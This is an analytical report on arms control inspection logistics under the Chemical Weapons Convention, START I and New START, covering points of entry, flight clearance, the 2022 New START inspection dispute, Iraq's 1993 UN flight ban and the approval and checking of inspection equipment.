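In June 2025, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that Syria's new government had given OPCW teams visas, security escorts and full access to sites, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). That month Syria and the OPCW concluded an agreement on the organisation's privileges and immunities. The OPCW's *General Obligations Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (2002) lists such an agreement among the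 early tasks for new members.

By October 2025, inspectors had visited 13 of more than 100 additional suspected locations and collected over 6,000 documents, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). The organisation had re-established a long-term presence in Syria. In March 2026, further visits were on hold because of the regional conflict, according to Rev's transcript of a UN briefing, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

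## Points of entry

Even when inspectors have visas, the treaties let the inspected state decide where they land, so a team can't choose the airfield nearest the site to save time.

Governments have practical reasons for requiring inspectors to arrive at designated points of entry. Few could keep border guards, customs officers and people who can recognise approved equipment on call at every airfield. A fixed destination also makes the flight path predictable, so a foreign crew cannot justify flying over a naval base on the way to a chemical plant. The START I inspection protocol, published by the United States Department of State, let aircraft carrying inspectors land only at points of entry. Cargo aircraft supplying the permanent monitors at the other side's missile plants could use a nearer airport, but only if the inspected side agreed to each flight.

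A point of entry can be a military airfield. Inspection aircraft bound for START I's San Francisco point of entry had to land at Travis Air Force Base, north-east of the city. If a team came to San Francisco's civilian airport on a commercial flight, American officials had to provide transport to the base. Up to two diplomats from the inspecting side could meet an inspection aircraft there if their embassy telephoned the State Department at least four hours before the landing with their names and their car's registration number.

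Inspectors also benefit from arriving where officials expect them. START I required escorts to meet a team as soon as its aircraft landed and speed its members, baggage and equipment into the country. Diplomats from the inspectors' own embassy also had to be there, and could have witnessed any attempt to turn the team away. New START kept both requirements, according to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty.

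Under Part II of the CWC's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state must provide parking, guards, servicing and fuel at the airport for an aircraft that the Secretariat owns or has chartered. It may not charge landing fees, but the Secretariat pays for the fuel, guards and servicing. The state must also arrange transport, interpreters, lodging, meals and medical care, and the OPCW reimburses it. Under New START, the inspected side paid for the inspectors' meals, lodging and transport, which was easier to accept because its own inspectors received the same hospitality. Both nuclear treaties also gave inspectors secure storage at the airport for equipment they would need again.

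Under the CWC, the deadlines for bringing a team to the site and letting it in run from the team's arrival at the point of entry. If the team landed elsewhere, the two sides would have no agreed start time for these deadlines.

### The 12-hour rule

A state must name its points of entry within 30 days after the CWC enters into force for it. Part II requires that a team be able to reach any inspection site from at least one of them within 12 hours. Because a challenge inspection can go to undeclared places, a state must consider more than its declared plants when choosing the points. The Secretariat sends the list of points to all members, who need it because a request for a challenge inspection must name the point of entry.

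A state may change its points of entry by notifying the Secretariat, and the change takes effect 30 days later. According to Part II, this delay allows time to inform the other members. It also prevents a government from closing the most convenient airport when it learns of an upcoming inspection, since the inspectors would normally finish before the change took effect.

If the Secretariat thinks that a state has too few points of entry for timely inspections, or that a proposed change would delay them, it must consult that state. This remedy is weak because Part II sets no deadline for the consultations and does not suspend the change while they continue. It also does not require the Director-General to refer the dispute to the Executive Council, although the rules on refusing inspectors do require a referral.

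The wording addresses states that designate too few points of entry or make harmful changes to them, but it is less clear about a state that chose a poorly connected airport in the first place. An airport with two international flights a week could satisfy the 12-hour rule, which covers only the journey after landing. The team would then have to wait for seats, as in Cataldo's scenario, or find a charter flight.

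### How far a team can travel in 12 hours

Part II also requires the inspected state to help the team reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival, where help is necessary. The state's check of the team's equipment has to fit into those 12 hours, so a long check reduces the distance that the team can cover. An illustrative calculation shows by how much. It rests on these assumptions:

- A bus averages 50 kilometres an hour. In Cataldo's scenario the inspectors' bus took five hours to cover about 150 miles, or 240 kilometres.
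- Roads are 30% longer than a straight line between the same two places.
- A domestic flight averages 700 kilometres an hour. Loading and unloading take two hours in total, and the drive from the last airfield to the site takes another two.
- The country is a square with sides of 3,000 kilometres, which makes it slightly smaller than China or the United States. Its points of entry form a regular grid.

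With no equipment check, the bus can cover 600 kilometres of road, or about 460 kilometres in a straight line. An airport with that reach can serve a square of about 650 kilometres a side, because the corners of the square are 460 kilometres from its centre. Five of these squares span each side of the country, so 25 airports are needed to cover it all.

| Time spent checking equipment | Reach by road | Points needed | Reach by air | Points needed |
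|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 km | 25 | 5,600 km | 1 |
| 4 hours | 310 km | 49 | 2,800 km | 1 |
| 6 hours | 230 km | 100 | 1,400 km | 4 |

A more efficient layout than a grid would need somewhat fewer airports, and mountains or bad roads would require more. Both effects are much smaller than the difference between road and air travel. A large country that moves inspectors by bus needs dozens of points of entry, while one that flies them onward needs only a few.

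The figures for air travel assume that an aircraft is waiting and that every site has a usable airfield within two hours' drive. The inspected state controls both, since it provides or arranges the transport. It could therefore name a single airport as its point of entry, relying on domestic flights to reach the sites, and later say that no aircraft was available. It would then miss the 12-hour deadline but could blame the weather or a broken aircraft.

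The United States appears to rely heavily on domestic flights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US Commerce Department bulletin, names only Washington Dulles International Airport as the point of entry for challenge inspections. Los Angeles is about 3,700 kilometres from Dulles. On the assumptions above, a team could reach Los Angeles in a little over nine hours, which leaves less than three for checking its equipment. Honolulu is about 7,700 kilometres from Dulles and the flight alone would take 11 hours, so the United States would need another point of entry to meet the 12-hour rule for Hawaii.

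This matters less in a challenge inspection, because the deadlines are longer. Part X of the annex, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the inspected state up to 24 hours after the team's arrival to bring it to a declared facility and up to 36 hours for other sites. A team could reach Honolulu from Dulles within either limit. The 12-hour rule still determines where the airports must be, but a state can keep a challenge inspection team waiting well beyond 12 hours without breaking the treaty.

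### Two points of entry on each side

Under New START, each side had two points of entry. The treaty's shared database listed the airports and inspection sites for each, and a team could inspect only the sites listed for the point where it landed. The treaty did not limit how far a site could be from an airport.

The treaty instead required the inspected side to bring the team to the site within 24 hours of the time set for naming it. START I had allowed nine hours for most sites and 24 for bases with road-mobile missiles. *New START ABA* says the negotiators chose 24 hours so that inspectors could travel safely and fewer teams would arrive late because of weather or transport problems. The longer deadline was easier to meet but gave the inspected side more time before the team arrived.

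Changing a point of entry took longer under New START and START I than under the CWC. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* made a change effective three months after notification, and START I required five months' notice. The periods were probably longer because a change could require the two sides to revise the list of sites and the flight routes, and to move any stored equipment.

The entry cities hardly changed in three decades. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, Soviet and later Russian teams entered the United States through Washington or San Francisco. American teams entered through Moscow or Ulan-Ude, a Siberian city near Lake Baikal, about 4,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Each country therefore had one point of entry for its western sites and another for its eastern ones.

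The break-up of the Soviet Union added three more points of entry under START I, one each in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and become parties to the treaty. At a Pentagon briefing, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out American inspections, said his teams would visit 65 locations in Russia and these three countries through five points of entry. Teams from the four countries would visit 38 sites in the United States.

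### What the choice of airport gives away

The inspected state can infer something about where the team is going from the airport it will use. Under New START, the announcement of a visit included the point of entry but not the site. If the point of entry was San Francisco, every base assigned to the Washington airport could carry on as usual. Govan did not say how the 38 American sites under START I were divided between the two points, but an even split would have left 19 possible sites once the airport was known. In Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the announcement revealed less, because each had only one airport the team could use.

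More points of entry shorten the drive, but they also let the state infer more about the destination from the team's choice of airport. In the square country above, each of the 25 airports serves 360,000 square kilometres, about the size of Germany, so the state would know roughly where to look once it learned which airport the team would use. A state with only one airport would learn nothing this way.

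A state requesting an inspection under the CWC can hide which site it suspects by naming an airport far from it, because Part II does not tie each site to one point of entry. This adds travel time, and it works only until the inspected state learns which site is meant. New START ruled out this tactic by using fixed lists that tied each site to a point of entry.

The timing of that announcement differs greatly between the treaties. Under New START, the team leader named the site in writing no later than four hours after landing. START I instead required the team to wait at least four hours after the expected landing time, with a maximum of 24 or 48 hours depending on the type of inspection. Every base on a list could therefore be left uncertain for up to two days about whether it would be inspected. New START shortened this period, which reduced both the surprise and the disruption.

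New START made up for some of this by restricting movement at the site. When a team chose an operating base for missiles, submarines or bombers, the base had to stop removing items subject to inspection within one hour of the time set for naming it. The restriction applied while the inspectors traveled to the base, which could still take most of a day.

Under the treaty, if fewer than half of the long-range missiles assigned to a land base were there, the team leader could inspect it anyway, choose another site on the same list, or leave the country without using up one of the inspecting side's annual inspections. The threshold was 30% for submarine-launched missiles and 70% for bombers. A side therefore gained little by keeping a base nearly empty, because the team could go to another one.

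Under the CWC, the inspected state learns the site much earlier. The requesting state must supply the location in time for the Director-General to tell the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team's planned landing. The inspected state need not begin recording vehicles that leave the site until 12 hours after the team lands, so it can know the location for 24 hours before it has to record departures. Even then, the rules do not stop vehicles from leaving. Under New START, the corresponding interval was one hour, and the base had to keep its missiles in place.

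The CWC's negotiators had reasons to accept the earlier warning. New START inspections went to declared facilities whose diagrams the two governments had exchanged, but a CWC challenge inspection may go to a private company whose managers have never heard of the OPCW. In the time the warning allows, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has to ask the facility whether it consents to the inspection and, if it does not, help the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.

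The early warning goes to the government, which need not pass it on immediately. Bureau of Industry and Security rules let American officials give the owner written notice "at any appropriate time" after the OPCW's message. This discretion could preserve some surprise if a company were making a banned chemical without its government's knowledge. It would not help if the government were running the programme, which is the main concern in a challenge inspection.

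### Sites on another state's territory

Part II covers several cases in which a state has obligations at places outside its borders, where it may not control the airport. If the state that owns the facility and the host state both belong to the CWC, the owning state remains the inspected state, with all the usual rights and duties. The host state must facilitate the inspection and provide the support the team needs to work on time. The Director-General must notify both states at the same time.

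Part II does not specify which country's airport the team should use. For an inspection at Guantánamo Bay, the request could presumably name an American point of entry, and the team could then fly about 2,100 kilometres from Dulles to the base. A team entering through Cuba would need both governments' agreement to cross the guarded boundary between Cuban territory and the base. The American route looks easier, although Cuba would still learn of the inspection at the same time as the United States.

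The same paragraph requires CWC members to facilitate transit when a team must cross their territory between the point of entry and the site. An overland journey from Moscow to Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic separated from the rest of the country, would pass through other members, such as Belarus and Lithuania. Part II does not set a time limit for facilitating transit, so an argument at a border could use up hours that the inspected state has promised to the team.

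The problem was larger under the INF Treaty, because the United States had missile bases in five Western European countries that were not parties to it. In December 1987 the United States signed an agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany under which those countries would admit Soviet inspectors. Their governments wanted the treaty to succeed, and the Americans knew in advance which bases the inspectors could visit. In a challenge inspection, the host might have no such interest and only hours to consider the matter.

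The CWC can require less when the host state has not joined it. If a member has a facility in Israel, for example, which signed the convention but never ratified it, the member must take all necessary measures to ensure that the inspection can go ahead and that Israel accepts the inspectors. Israel has no duty under the convention to admit them. If it refuses, the member must show that it did everything necessary to obtain access.

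Conversely, a state outside the convention can control land that belongs to a member. Most governments regard the Golan Heights as Syrian territory, but Israel controls them. If another member requested an inspection of an Israeli facility there, Part II would require Syria to take all the measures expected of both an inspected state and a host state. Syria could name a point of entry and issue the visas, but it could not take the team past an Israeli checkpoint, and it would meet its obligation by showing that it had tried to do so.

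## Flight clearance for inspection aircraft

Inspectors who buy airline tickets don't need to arrange flight clearance, because the airline already has permission to fly to the airport. In Cataldo's scenario, though, waiting for airline seats caused the longest delay. A chartered or government-owned aircraft can leave as soon as the team is ready, but it needs clearance from the inspected state and often from the countries on its route.

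### Ordinary permission to fly

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on international aviation, gives every state sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. It treats military, customs and police aircraft as *state aircraft*, which may not fly over or land in another country without that country's authorisation. An air force transport carrying inspectors therefore needs this authorisation.

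The convention gives more freedom to civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights. They may cross a member's territory, or stop there to refuel, without prior permission. But if an aircraft flies for hire and sets down passengers, the country where it lands may impose any conditions it considers desirable, and many countries require a permit. An aircraft that the OPCW charters flies for hire, so the right to cross a member's territory doesn't guarantee that it can set down the inspection team there.

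Governments usually request permission for state aircraft through their embassies. The United States asks embassies to apply at least 72 hours before the aircraft arrives, and some governments want a week or more. Even 72 hours is six times the 12-hour minimum notice for a challenge inspection under the CWC. The foreign ministry also learns from the application that a team is coming.

### Clearance before anyone plans an inspection

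Part II of the CWC's Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, removes the wait for flight clearance by requiring each state to supply a standing diplomatic clearance number within 30 days after the convention enters into force for that state. The number covers non-scheduled aircraft that carry inspection teams and their equipment into and out of the state's territory. The state and the Technical Secretariat also agree on the aircraft's routes to the point of entry, and these must follow established international airways.

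Two deadlines apply once a flight is planned, and both count back from the aircraft's departure from the last airfield before it enters the state's airspace:

- At least six hours before that departure, the Secretariat must send the state a flight plan for the last leg. The plan follows the normal format for civil aircraft, and its remarks section gives the clearance number and identifies the aircraft as an inspection aircraft.
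- At least three hours before the departure, the state must ensure that its authorities have approved the plan, so that the team can arrive on time.

If the Secretariat files the flight plan at the latest permitted time, the state has three hours to approve it, possibly in the middle of the night. Part II does not specify what happens if the state fails to answer. A state that does not respond to the list of proposed inspectors is treated as accepting them all, but there is no equivalent rule for flight plans. The state would be breaching the convention, but few charter companies would send a crew into foreign airspace without approval on that basis.

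New START also required each side to issue standing clearance numbers, renewed every year. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* controlled the aircraft more closely than the CWC does. Within five days of the treaty's entry into force, each side had to list the types of aircraft it meant to use. The other side then had ten days to object, and silence counted as agreement. Adding or replacing a type later normally took three months. The CWC has no list of aircraft types, which suits an inspectorate that must charter whatever is available that day.

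Inspection flights under New START used the call sign START followed by a number, in the odd hundreds for American aircraft (such as START-301) and the even hundreds for Russian ones. A crew could have up to 10 members, or 15 if the inspected side agreed to admit more people for repairs. As under the CWC, the inspected side had to approve the flight plan at least three hours before the aircraft left the last airfield outside that side's airspace.

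New START also let inspectors arrive on scheduled flights instead of inspection aircraft wherever an airline served the point of entry, and the treaty's rules on inspection aircraft then did not apply. Inspectors could also share an aircraft arriving for a mission under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. That option ended when the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

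### How the flight plan adds to the warning

The CWC's six-hour rule can give a state more warning than the convention's minimum notice period. The Secretariat must file the flight plan at least six hours before the aircraft takes off on its last leg. If that leg takes *L* hours, the plan reaches the inspected state at least *L* + 6 hours before the team lands.

The notification of a challenge inspection is due 12 hours before landing, and the flight plan is due six hours before the aircraft departs on its last leg. If that leg takes six hours, the Director-General can send both at the same time, but if it takes longer, the Director-General has to send the flight plan first.

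| Length of last leg | Latest time for the flight plan | Latest time for the notification | Extra warning from the flight plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 hours before landing | 12 hours before landing | None |
| 6 hours | 12 hours before landing | 12 hours before landing | None |
| 8 hours | 14 hours before landing | 12 hours before landing | 2 hours |
| 12 hours | 18 hours before landing | 12 hours before landing | 6 hours |

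The flight plan does not name the site, so for those extra hours the state knows only that inspectors are coming and where they will land, which is still enough warning for a violator with a single secret plant.

Refuelling close to the border shortens the advance notice that a long flight gives the inspected country. A charter flying non-stop from Amsterdam to Washington Dulles, about 6,200 kilometres, takes seven and three-quarter hours at an average of 800 kilometres an hour. The United States must have the flight plan six hours before take-off, which is 13 hours and 45 minutes before landing. If the aircraft refuels at Halifax in Canada, the last leg is only about 1,300 kilometres and takes a little over an hour and a half. The flight plan for that leg can be filed less than eight hours before landing, when the aircraft is already over the Atlantic.

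The stop in Halifax shortens the warning by an hour and three-quarters and adds perhaps an hour and a half on the ground. It does not cut the warning to eight hours, because the notification is still due 12 hours before landing. The team also leaves Amsterdam before the deadline for approving its last leg, so if the approval never came, the inspectors would be stuck in Halifax. A stop is hardly worth making on the way to Washington, but on a 12-hour flight it could shorten the warning by up to six hours.

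These figures are the least warning that the rules allow, and a leak could still come before either message.

New START did not have this problem. It required at least 32 hours' notice of a team's arrival, so the flight plan could have preceded that notice only if the last leg of the flight had lasted more than 26 hours.

### Countries along the route

A standing clearance number binds only the state that issues it. Any other country the aircraft crosses on the way can turn it back.

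The CWC does little to help inspection aircraft get clearance to cross other countries on the way to an inspection, even though nearly every country belongs to it. Its transit rules cover inspectors' visas and immunity, but the clearance number is only for flights to and from the inspected country. The duty to facilitate transit begins at the point of entry, so it does not help an aircraft on its way there. The Secretariat could appeal to members' general duty to cooperate with the OPCW, but that duty sets no deadline and provides no clearance number for the flight plan.

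A civil charter can cross other countries more easily than a military transport, because the Chicago Convention lets it do so without prior permission. But the convention also allows a state to close its airspace temporarily in an emergency, provided that it treats all nationalities alike. In practice, governments have often closed their airspace to aircraft from particular countries with which they were in dispute.

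New START, which bound only the United States and Russia, did not address third countries' airspace either. This was not a concern for most of the treaty's term. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, Britain and Canada closed their airspace to Russian aircraft within days, and the United States followed at the start of March.

### The New START dispute

Inspections had stopped by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the two governments had been discussing how to resume them since mid-2021. In August 2022 the United States notified Russia that it intended to send a team. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called this notice "the trigger" for Russia's response and said it looked like "an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

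On 8 August, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave three travel-related reasons. Normal flights between the two countries had stopped. American allies and partners had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors to their points of entry. Countries along the possible routes had tightened visa requirements for Russian inspectors and crews. Because American inspectors faced none of these obstacles on their way to Russia, the ministry argued that the United States was "de facto depriving" Russia of its right to inspect. It said it had raised the airspace closures with the countries concerned and received no answer.

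The statement also cited the pandemic and the more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States, so Russia might have kept its facilities closed even if every country on the route had reopened its airspace.

At first the State Department said only that the two sides kept their discussions of the treaty confidential, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The association reports that on 16 August the department's spokesperson, Ned Price, said American sanctions were "fully compatible" with New START and did not prevent Russian inspectors from doing their work. The Russian embassy in Washington called this "misleading", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

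Washington then made resuming inspections the first step towards talks on a new treaty, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports. The two sides arranged to discuss the matter in Cairo from 29 November in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which New START had set up for such problems. The commission had last met in October 2021, according to PBS News' *State Department says U.S., Russia are set to talk*. Russia called off the Cairo meeting a day before it was due to start.

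### Could Russian inspectors have reached the United States?

Russia was right that its inspectors faced obstacles that American inspectors did not. An American aircraft could still fly through Europe or Japan to the Russian border, and from there it needed only Russia's permission. A Russian aircraft on the usual route to Washington would have met closed airspace almost as soon as it left Russia.

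But Russia's claim that these obstacles deprived it of its right to inspect is much weaker, because there were other routes to the United States. No state can close the airspace over the high seas. San Francisco is about 6,000 kilometres across the Pacific from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, and an aircraft can fly that route without entering any third country's airspace. Washington is harder to reach, but a route from Murmansk around the north of Norway, between Iceland and the Faroe Islands and down the Atlantic would be roughly 7,500 kilometres long. Russia has government aircraft that can fly that far.

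New START allowed the necessary changes to flight routes and aircraft types. The United States set the routes to its points of entry and could change them with 30 days' notice. Russia could have added its long-range aircraft to the agreed types in three months if they were not already included.

Russian inspectors could also have taken commercial flights. Direct flights had stopped, but the treaty's right to use scheduled flights did not require them to be direct. Turkish Airlines still flew to Moscow and also served Washington and San Francisco. Inspectors would have had to take their baggage through a Turkish airport, a drawback when carrying inspection equipment.

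The American claim holds up better, though it covers less than it seems to. The best evidence for it is the US retaliation in June 2023, which revoked the "existing visas" of Russian inspectors and the clearance numbers of their aircraft. At least some visas and the clearance numbers must therefore have been valid until then. The United States also turned down pending visa applications, which suggests that other inspectors had been waiting. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States had been ready to receive Russian teams since June 2022 and Russia had not announced one since 25 February 2020, so nobody had turned a Russian team away.

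Price, however, addressed only American measures, not the allies' airspace or the transit visas, which were the core of the Russian complaint. New START required each side to facilitate the other's inspections, and Russia could argue that this included asking friendly governments to let one aircraft through. That obligation is not in the text, and those governments were not parties to the treaty. Still, asking would have taken Washington little effort and left Russia with less to complain about.

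### Exemption, suspension and retaliation

Even a justified complaint about travel would not have entitled Russia to close its bases to inspectors. The clause it invoked let a side exempt facilities from inspection temporarily, in exceptional cases and for purposes consistent with the treaty. The United States understood the clause to cover events such as a natural disaster at a base or the base's use in military operations unrelated to the two countries' nuclear relationship. Russia exempted every facility at once, for reasons that had nothing to do with conditions at any of them.

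In its annual report on the treaty, published on 31 January 2023, the US State Department found that Russia had "not cited any specific conditions at any specific facilities" that would justify an exemption, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) quotes the report's conclusion that Russia had failed to comply with its duty to facilitate inspections. The department also found Russia non-compliant over the cancelled meeting, because the treaty's protocol required the commission to meet within 45 days of the requested date.

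Russia's complaint that the Americans had tried to resume inspections "without prior arrangement" fails for a similar reason. New START required 32 hours' notice and no other arrangement, since inspections can't be made at short notice if the other side must agree to each one. Russia could fairly say that, after a pause of more than two years, it had expected to settle the terms first, but the commission was the place to do that, and Russia cancelled its meeting.

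American intelligence analysts doubted that travel was the real reason Russia stopped the inspections. Four days after Russia's announcement, the National Intelligence Council judged in *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022) that Russia had "probably" acted out of frustration with American military and intelligence support for Ukraine. This was the opinion of one party to the dispute, but the council wrote it for officials rather than the public. It also fits the conditions Putin set for returning when he suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty in February 2023. Bugos reports that he wanted an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks, and he did not ask for flights or visas.

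On 1 June 2023 the United States withdrew the visas and clearance numbers. It also stopped sending Russia most of the notifications the treaty required, such as those about changes in missile locations. The US State Department called these steps lawful *countermeasures*, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but that international law allows in order to bring a state that has committed a breach back into compliance. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible.

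The label matters because New START's annex required each side to issue clearance numbers to the other, so withdrawing them without a prior Russian breach would have been a breach by the United States. The American case is fairly strong. Russia was already refusing American teams, the treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and the United States could have restored the clearance numbers quickly. General treaty law allows suspension in some circumstances, such as after a serious breach by the other side, but Russia would have had to show that allied airspace closures amounted to an American breach.

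In practice the countermeasures changed nothing, since no Russian team was on its way. But from that day American measures did prevent Russian inspectors from traveling to the United States, which made Russia's original complaint true.

The loss of inspections made the United States increasingly uncertain about Russia's arsenal. New START had let American inspectors pick a missile at a base and count the warheads on it, up to ten times a year. In the last exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024 says that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of that year. It adds that inspections would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed all of it.

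### Iraq's ban on UN flights

UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq, flew its inspectors from Bahrain to Habbaniyah, an airfield west of Baghdad. On 7 January 1993, Iraq told the commission that UNSCOM could no longer use its own aircraft. Inspectors could come on Iraqi aircraft or drive from Jordan, a journey of more than 800 kilometres.

Iraq had no legal case for restricting inspection flights, because Security Council resolution 707, adopted in August 1991, demanded that it let the inspectors fly aeroplanes and helicopters throughout the country on the commission's terms. The inspectors could use their own aircraft and whichever Iraqi airfields they thought most suitable. These rights went far beyond those in the CWC and New START, under which the inspected state chooses the airport and approves each flight plan.

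Iraq's alternatives would also have damaged the inspections. If inspectors had flown on Iraqi aircraft, the government would have known who was coming and when, and could have cancelled a flight by reporting a faulty engine. Driving from Jordan would have given it most of a day's warning after the team crossed the border.

The Security Council declared on 8 January that the ban was a material breach of the resolution that had ended the Gulf War, and warned of serious consequences. It repeated the warning on 11 January. Iraq then offered to admit the flights on conditions that the UN rejected. At one point Iraq said it could not guarantee their safety, which would deter a crew as much as an outright refusal.

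American, British and French aircraft bombed air defence sites in southern Iraq on 13 January. On 17 January the United States fired cruise missiles at an industrial complex near Baghdad that had been part of Iraq's nuclear programme, and more air strikes followed the next day. On 19 January, Iraq agreed to let the UN flights resume after a 12-day ban, and inspectors flew in within days.

The bombing, which was only partly a response to the flight ban, probably hastened Iraq's decision to give way. Iraq had also moved missiles into the southern no-fly zone and sent men into Kuwait to seize weapons left there after the war. Iraq may also have given way because Bill Clinton was to replace George Bush as president the next day, and it said that it wanted better relations with the new administration.

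## Inspection equipment: approval, checks on arrival and storage near the sites

After an inspection aircraft lands, the inspected state still has to let the cargo through. Without instruments, inspectors can count missiles and read labels, but they can't tell a nerve agent from a pesticide. The state fears that the instruments will collect more than the treaty allows, such as radio traffic from a nearby air base, while the inspectorate fears that the state will tamper with them or keep out the one inspectors need most.

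States have some reason to fear that inspection equipment could be used for spying. Iraq had to admit UNSCOM's equipment without delay, and no agreed list limited what the commission could bring. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening devices in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's monitoring cameras. The devices had intercepted Iraqi military communications, reportedly without the commission's knowledge. UNSCOM had left Iraq by then, but the reports helped discredit it, and the Security Council replaced it that December.

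### The CWC's approved list

Under Part II of the CWC's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, an inspected state may not restrict approved equipment that the Technical Secretariat considers necessary for an inspection. The Secretariat draws up the equipment list and the Conference of the States Parties approves it, so every member state has a say in what inspectors may carry before a team arrives.

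The Conference adopted the first list of approved inspection equipment on 23 May 1997, less than four weeks after the convention entered into force. After a year of inspections, the Secretariat wanted new items and different specifications, according to OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998). The Secretariat now uses OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), which the Conference adopted after a review.

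The list describes kinds of equipment, and the Secretariat can buy any model that meets the specifications. In April 2026 the Secretariat announced four purchases in the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026): a magnifying glass, a wheeled bag, a head lamp certified for explosive atmospheres and an Apple AirTag. It planned to start using them 30 days later.

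The AirTag shows why a state might want to look at even a small purchase. The Secretariat, which presumably bought it to track baggage, listed it as satellite positioning equipment, but an AirTag contains no satellite receiver. Nearby Apple devices relay its position to its owner, and these could include the phones of a chemical plant's staff.

States may examine new equipment before inspectors use it on their territory. The Conference decided that each state should have timely access to every item on the list and to information about how inspectors use it. A state that "finds that it is denied such access" may refuse to let inspectors use that item on its territory. Part II does not contain this ground for refusal, and the state itself judges whether it has had access. The risk of abuse is greatest with new purchases, because a state could hardly claim that it had been denied access to an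 instrument that inspectors had used for twenty years.

The Secretariat can weaken such claims by repeating its invitations. It circulated the OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025) for this purpose in November 2025. A state that ignored the document would find it hard to complain later.

### Custody and the check on arrival

Part II requires the Secretariat to keep the equipment in its own custody, calibrate it and protect it against unauthorised alteration. Each item travels with documents and devices, such as seals, that show the Secretariat has approved it. For the state, unbroken seals are evidence that nobody has added a transmitter since the Secretariat approved the instrument. Inspectors can also check the seals to see whether anyone opened it on the way.

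The state may check the equipment at the point of entry in the presence of the inspectors. It may exclude an item that lacks its authentication documents and devices, or that does not match the description of the approved equipment for that type of inspection. The match must be "to the satisfaction of the inspected State Party", which gives a hostile official latitude to find fault. Part II provides no appeal at the airport. The team can carry a spare of each vital instrument, but this adds to the freight, and officials who reject one analyser for a trivial reason may reject the spare too.

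The state may also check the equipment when the team leaves. Officials can compare what goes out with what came in, to guard against a device being left behind in a factory.

A thorough check takes time because spot checks are unlikely to find a single doctored instrument. If one of 200 cases contains a listening device, officials who open 20 at random have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. To be certain of finding it, they must open all 200, which may explain why Tucker's participants expected a full check to last four to six hours.

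Part II says the check must be "without prejudice to the prescribed time-frames", so it does not extend the deadline for bringing the team to the site. In a challenge inspection, a state would break the convention if it spent 40 hours on the check, but not if it used most of the time before the deadline.

A team could split up so that some inspectors leave with the cleared equipment while others stay with the remaining cases, but only if the inspected state agrees to drive them.

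If the team lacks a piece of equipment, it may ask to use the site's, and the state must comply "to the extent it can". This helps with a forklift or a ladder, but an analysis done on the suspected plant's own laboratory equipment is much less useful unless the inspectors can test that equipment with samples whose contents they know.

### New START's short list of tools

New START inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which takes far less equipment than chemical analysis. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* listed what a team could bring, including two pocket calculators, two magnetic compasses, ten flashlights and five measuring tapes. START I had allowed American teams 15 measuring tapes, according to the United States Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

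Escorts from the inspected side could examine the equipment each time it entered the country, and they had to finish before the team left the airport for the site. They presumed a listed model was harmless but could object that it had been modified. If they thought an item could do something unconnected with the inspection, they could impound it until the team went home. The two governments then argued about it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

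This right was as open to abuse as the power to exclude equipment under the CWC, but the inspected side gained less from a slow examination. This was because the examination used up the 24 hours allowed for the journey, and the base could not move its missiles in the meantime.

Replacing equipment was easy or hard depending on how much the new item differed:

- For an identical item, the inspecting side only had to include the replacement, with its maker and model if known, in a list sent with the inspection notice.
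- For a different item with matching purpose and characteristics, the two sides had to agree through diplomatic channels before delivery.
- If the purpose or characteristics differed, the commission had to agree.

All three also required the inspected side's agreement to the replacement. Inspectors could bring phones and other personal electronics only if the inspected side agreed, and could never use them at the site.

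### Instruments supplied by the inspected side

New START addressed the fear of spying partly by having the inspected side supply the most sensitive equipment. That side provided the digital camera, and an escort took the photographs after the inspectors had agreed on the view. It also provided the satellite receivers used to confirm the location of missile silos, so the inspectors needed some assurance that the receivers were not rigged to show the expected location.

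The inspectors could test two receivers near the airport at reference points whose coordinates both sides had accepted. An escort chose one point and an inspector the other. A reading passed if its latitude and longitude were each within 12 seconds of the accepted coordinates, which is about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a container until they reached the silo. If they found the seal broken there, they recorded it and continued the inspection.

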